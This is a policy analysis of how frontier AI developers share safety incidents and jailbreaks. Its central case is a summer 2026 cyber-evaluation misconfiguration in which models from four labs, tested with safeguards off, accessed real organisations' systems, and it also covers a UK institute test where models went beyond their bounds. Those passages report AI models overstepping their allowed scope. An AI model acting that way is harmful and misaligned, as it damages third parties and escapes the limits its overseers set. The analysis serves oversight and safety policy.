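Four of the Forum's members ran into the same problem in the summer of 2026, and some of the dates are public, which allows a closer look at whether the sharing works.

Developers hire outside firms to measure how well their models can hack. The model attacks a simulated network, often with its usual safeguards switched off so that the testers can see what it can do. One of these firms, Irregular, meant its simulation to have no internet connection, but a misconfiguration left one open. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google then got into the systems of real organisations. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular regards all four companies' cases as one issue.

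| Company | When the breaches happened | How the company found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Earliest in April | Its own review, begun on 23 July | 30 July |
| **OpenAI** | Date not published | Notice from Irregular on 29 July | 4 August |
| **Meta** | Date not published | Notice from Irregular | 5 August |
| **Google** | May | Its own detection in July, it says; Irregular also told it late that month | 18 September |

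The chain of disclosures began with OpenAI's public statement on 21 July about the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It suspended its cyber evaluations on the first day, found all three breaches on the second, and told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case and mentioned related incidents at other developers, according to OpenAI (2026). Meta said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* that it had also heard from Irregular.

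Google said nothing publicly about its case until The Wall Street Journal reported it. Google then confirmed that Gemini had accessed systems at three companies and said the model had stopped by itself each time (The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*). The company argued that it had not needed to disclose the incidents because the model had stopped, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*.

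All four companies therefore knew by the end of July, within about a week of Anthropic's discovery. That is fairly quick, but the documented warnings came from a public post and a shared supplier, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions the Forum in its account. The companies may still have used it privately. For instance, Anthropic could have alerted the other members on 24 July, which might be how Google came to find its own cases. So these events don't show whether the Forum helped or failed.

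### What could an earlier warning have prevented?

If Anthropic had noticed the first breach in April and told the other members, Google would have had a reason to check Irregular's set-up before its own test in May and might have avoided all three intrusions.

But Anthropic didn't notice until late July. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't detected anything either, so for about three months no company could have sent a warning, however good the channel. Anthropic then took three days to tell Irregular, which took another two to tell OpenAI. Faster sharing could have saved a few days at most, and the published dates don't show whether any of the breaches happened in those days.

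A quick warning might have been more useful to a tester outside the Forum. On 25 July, the day after Anthropic found its three cases, Britain's AI Security Institute started a cyber evaluation of its own. According to OpenAI, the institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet but had not explicitly told them what they were allowed to do there. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved a model from another developer. The institute's monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, and staff contained it in about an hour.

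If the institute had known on 24 July that models were mistaking real companies for part of an exercise, it might have written clearer instructions or postponed the test. An alert sent only to the Forum's six members might never have reached it. But OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face attack four days before the test and the institute went ahead anyway, so a vague second warning probably wouldn't have changed its decision.

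A problem like this does not clearly fit any of the three categories in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement. An open connection at a supplier is neither a flaw in a model nor an attack on one. The breaches did show that models could get into real companies' systems, which might count as a capability of concern, but other developers mostly needed to be told to check the connection. The Forum defends its narrow scope by saying it keeps shared information "actionable", but this warning would have been very actionable.

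SAFE, the exchange that the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed that August, would accept such cases. According to Infosecurity Magazine, its backers argue that the industry has "no broadly adopted community framework" for sharing operational failures in confidence. They were promoting their own proposal, but the summer's events support this claim.

The missing safeguard may have been basic controls during testing, though, rather than a sharing body. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026) that cutting off the internet during testing is one of the "basic control measures". Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular could both have checked the connections beforehand and read the test records more carefully. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Irregular has since cut internet access for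 all the models it tests. Irregular is also writing a paper on safer testing. OpenAI said it would bring together evaluators, national institutes and other developers to improve practice, a wider group than the Forum's membership.

### The record of older systems

The US government has far more experience of sharing information than the AI companies do, and its record suggests that a channel should not be judged by its volume. The 2015 Sharing Act required the government to build Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that CISA has run since 2016. It passes threat indicators between agencies and companies automatically, usually without anyone reading them first.

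The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, has audited the service several times. In 2020 the auditors found that more organisations had joined and the volume of indicators had grown, but the quality of the information had improved little, partly because few participants sent in indicators of their own. In 2024 they found that the volume had fallen by more than 90 per cent between 2020 and 2022, and that use of the service was at its lowest since 2017. A large part of the fall in volume occurred because one federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns.

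So a service with many subscribers depended heavily on one supplier, and the Forum could have the same weakness. If one member finds most of the jailbreaks shared through the channel, a change in that company's policy would deprive the other five of most of the benefit, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

The ISACs have had trouble getting members to contribute since the beginning. Few banks reported the Love Bug worm, for example. But a member can receive more than it gives without free-riding. A small bank may see few new attacks, and protecting it is part of an ISAC's purpose. The same would be true of a small AI developer with no specialist team looking for jailbreaks. A company that withholds valuable findings is more worrying, and counting contributions can't reveal that.

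### Who is outside

The Forum's six members don't include xAI, the French developer Mistral or any Chinese company. Outside graders think that most of these companies are also less open in general. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives these grades for information sharing, based on ten indicators:

| | Companies and grades |
|---|---|
| **Forum members** | Anthropic B+; OpenAI B−; Google DeepMind B−; Meta D+ |
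| **Non-members** | xAI D; Alibaba Cloud D; Z.ai D; DeepSeek D−; Mistral D− |

Meta scored only slightly better than the companies outside the Forum. The index doesn't cover Amazon or Microsoft, and graders can't see confidential exchanges, so the scores are weak evidence of what members share through the Forum. But they do suggest that inviting a secretive company to join wouldn't by itself make it forthcoming.

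Leaving a capable developer out weakens the protection that members give one another. If all six members retrain their filters after a warning about a biological jailbreak, someone who wants the dangerous answers can still try the same technique on a seventh company's model, and that company may not know the technique exists. The members lose too, because the seventh company may have seen the technique first and had no trusted way to tell them. Government may be able to fill part of this gap. In May, xAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to let the US government test their models before release, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). But xAI's rivals won't learn what officials find in its model unless the officials tell them.

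Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need different information. Once people have downloaded a model, they can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't fix or recall their copies, so a warning about a new jailbreak is of little use. Tests for dangerous capabilities would be much more useful if the developer received them before release.

Chinese developers are the hardest case. Several publish strong open-weight models, so their safety decisions affect people everywhere, and a warning about a model's biological capabilities could matter as much to them as to American developers. But Meserole describes adversarial distillation by foreign rivals as a threat to American security, and three of the Forum's members share information partly to detect it. Those members are unlikely to give Chinese developers a collection of working jailbreaks, and export controls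 might prevent it. A general warning without attack techniques would be less risky for both sides.

Independent researchers find many jailbreaks and can report them to each developer, but they don't receive what the developers tell one another. The Forum has invited them to comment on its rating scale, which is useful but doesn't give them access to that information.

Governments are also outside, though many developers brief them separately. By Meserole's account, those briefings have not been enough. He told Congress that he had joined the Forum because the public and policymakers would need trusted channels for learning about frontier AI. He also said that policymakers had a "relatively low" awareness of how fast models' hacking abilities were improving, and that anyone who had been surprised should treat it as a wake-up call. Published test results showed the trend. If officials missed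 it, they may have lacked people to interpret the information more than the information itself.

### Would a larger group leak more?

Each new member raises the risk of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that every company has a 2 per cent chance of leaking something serious in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such leak that year is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ for *n* companies, or about 11 per cent for six members and 33 per cent for twenty.

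The real risk might rise faster, because the first companies to join had the best-documented safety records. Existing members might also share less once a company they didn't trust joined, so twenty cautious companies could end up sharing less in total than six open ones.

These risks depend heavily on what the companies share. A leaked jailbreak helps attackers at once, so there is a strong case for sharing jailbreaks with only a few recipients. A leaked message telling developers to check an evaluator's internet connection might embarrass the evaluator, but it would hardly help a criminal once the connection was closed. The Forum could send warnings like that to almost any developer or testing organisation, and share attack techniques only with companies that have signed the agreement.

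Because the Forum keeps everything inside the group, critics can also argue that it entrenches incumbents. Six large companies decide, through their board, what counts as a frontier developer and whose safety record is good enough. A newcomer has to discover, at its own expense, attacks that its established rivals already know about. If customers or regulators began to treat membership as a mark of safety, the newcomer could also lose business.

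The Frontier Model Forum replies that its members are the companies at the frontier and the most directly engaged in fixing these problems. It says starting with them was a first step, and that it wants to raise "the baseline of AI safety knowledge industry-wide". It also publishes much of its work on safety practice for anyone to use. This was a good answer in the first year of the agreement, but it becomes less convincing the longer the promised pilot with other companies takes.

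The Forum can't easily claim large benefits for its members and also treat exclusion as a minor matter. If the shared information has produced real improvements, companies without it are at a disadvantage, and so are their users. The information probably isn't worth much if a company loses little by being left out.

### What a sharing body could publish

A body could publish a good deal about its performance without describing any jailbreak:

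| Measure | What it would reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Median time from discovery to sharing** | Whether warnings arrive in time to be useful | It leaves out the time before anyone noticed the problem |
| **Share of findings that also affect another member** | Whether members send material that others need | Companies may not test every finding |
| **Share of findings that lead to a fix, and the median time to fix** | Whether recipients act on warnings | A trivial repair counts as much as a major one |
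| **Share of findings that recipients already knew** | Whether the channel adds anything | Recipients have to keep honest records |
| **Number of members that contributed** | Whether the channel depends on one or two companies | A company can send in trivial findings |

Any measure of how often sharing leads to a fix would need a careful definition. Suppose that members share 40 jailbreaks in a year, that 12 of them work on at least one other company's model, and that recipients fix 9 of those. Recipients have then fixed 22.5 per cent of everything members sent, but 75 per cent of the findings that needed a fix. A body should publish both figures, because the first is a better measure of whether the material was relevant and the second of how recipients behave.

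A median can also hide the worst case. If companies pass on five findings after 1, 2, 2, 3 and 90 days, the median is two days, although one warning took three months. Publishing the longest delay next to the median would fix this. A body should also report how long problems went unnoticed. In the summer's breaches, findings were shared within days of discovery, but the first breach went undiscovered for about three months. Reporting only the time from discovery to sharing would have made a body's performance look excellent.

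The Forum's scale for cyber jailbreaks could make the figures more meaningful by separating severe jailbreaks from minor ones. If companies fixed severe jailbreaks in two days and minor ones in two months, a single average would make their response look worse than it was. Early figures would be rough, because the scale is preliminary and covers only cyber jailbreaks.

The Forum could make cases harder to trace to one of its six members by publishing once a year, after companies have fixed the problems, and by combining categories that contain only a few cases. Members could also describe an old case in a new model's system card, once every recipient has fixed the problem.

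Readers would still have to trust figures the companies compiled about themselves. An outside reviewer, bound to secrecy, could pick warnings at random and check the recipients' records to see who tested each one, what they changed and whether they would have found the problem anyway.
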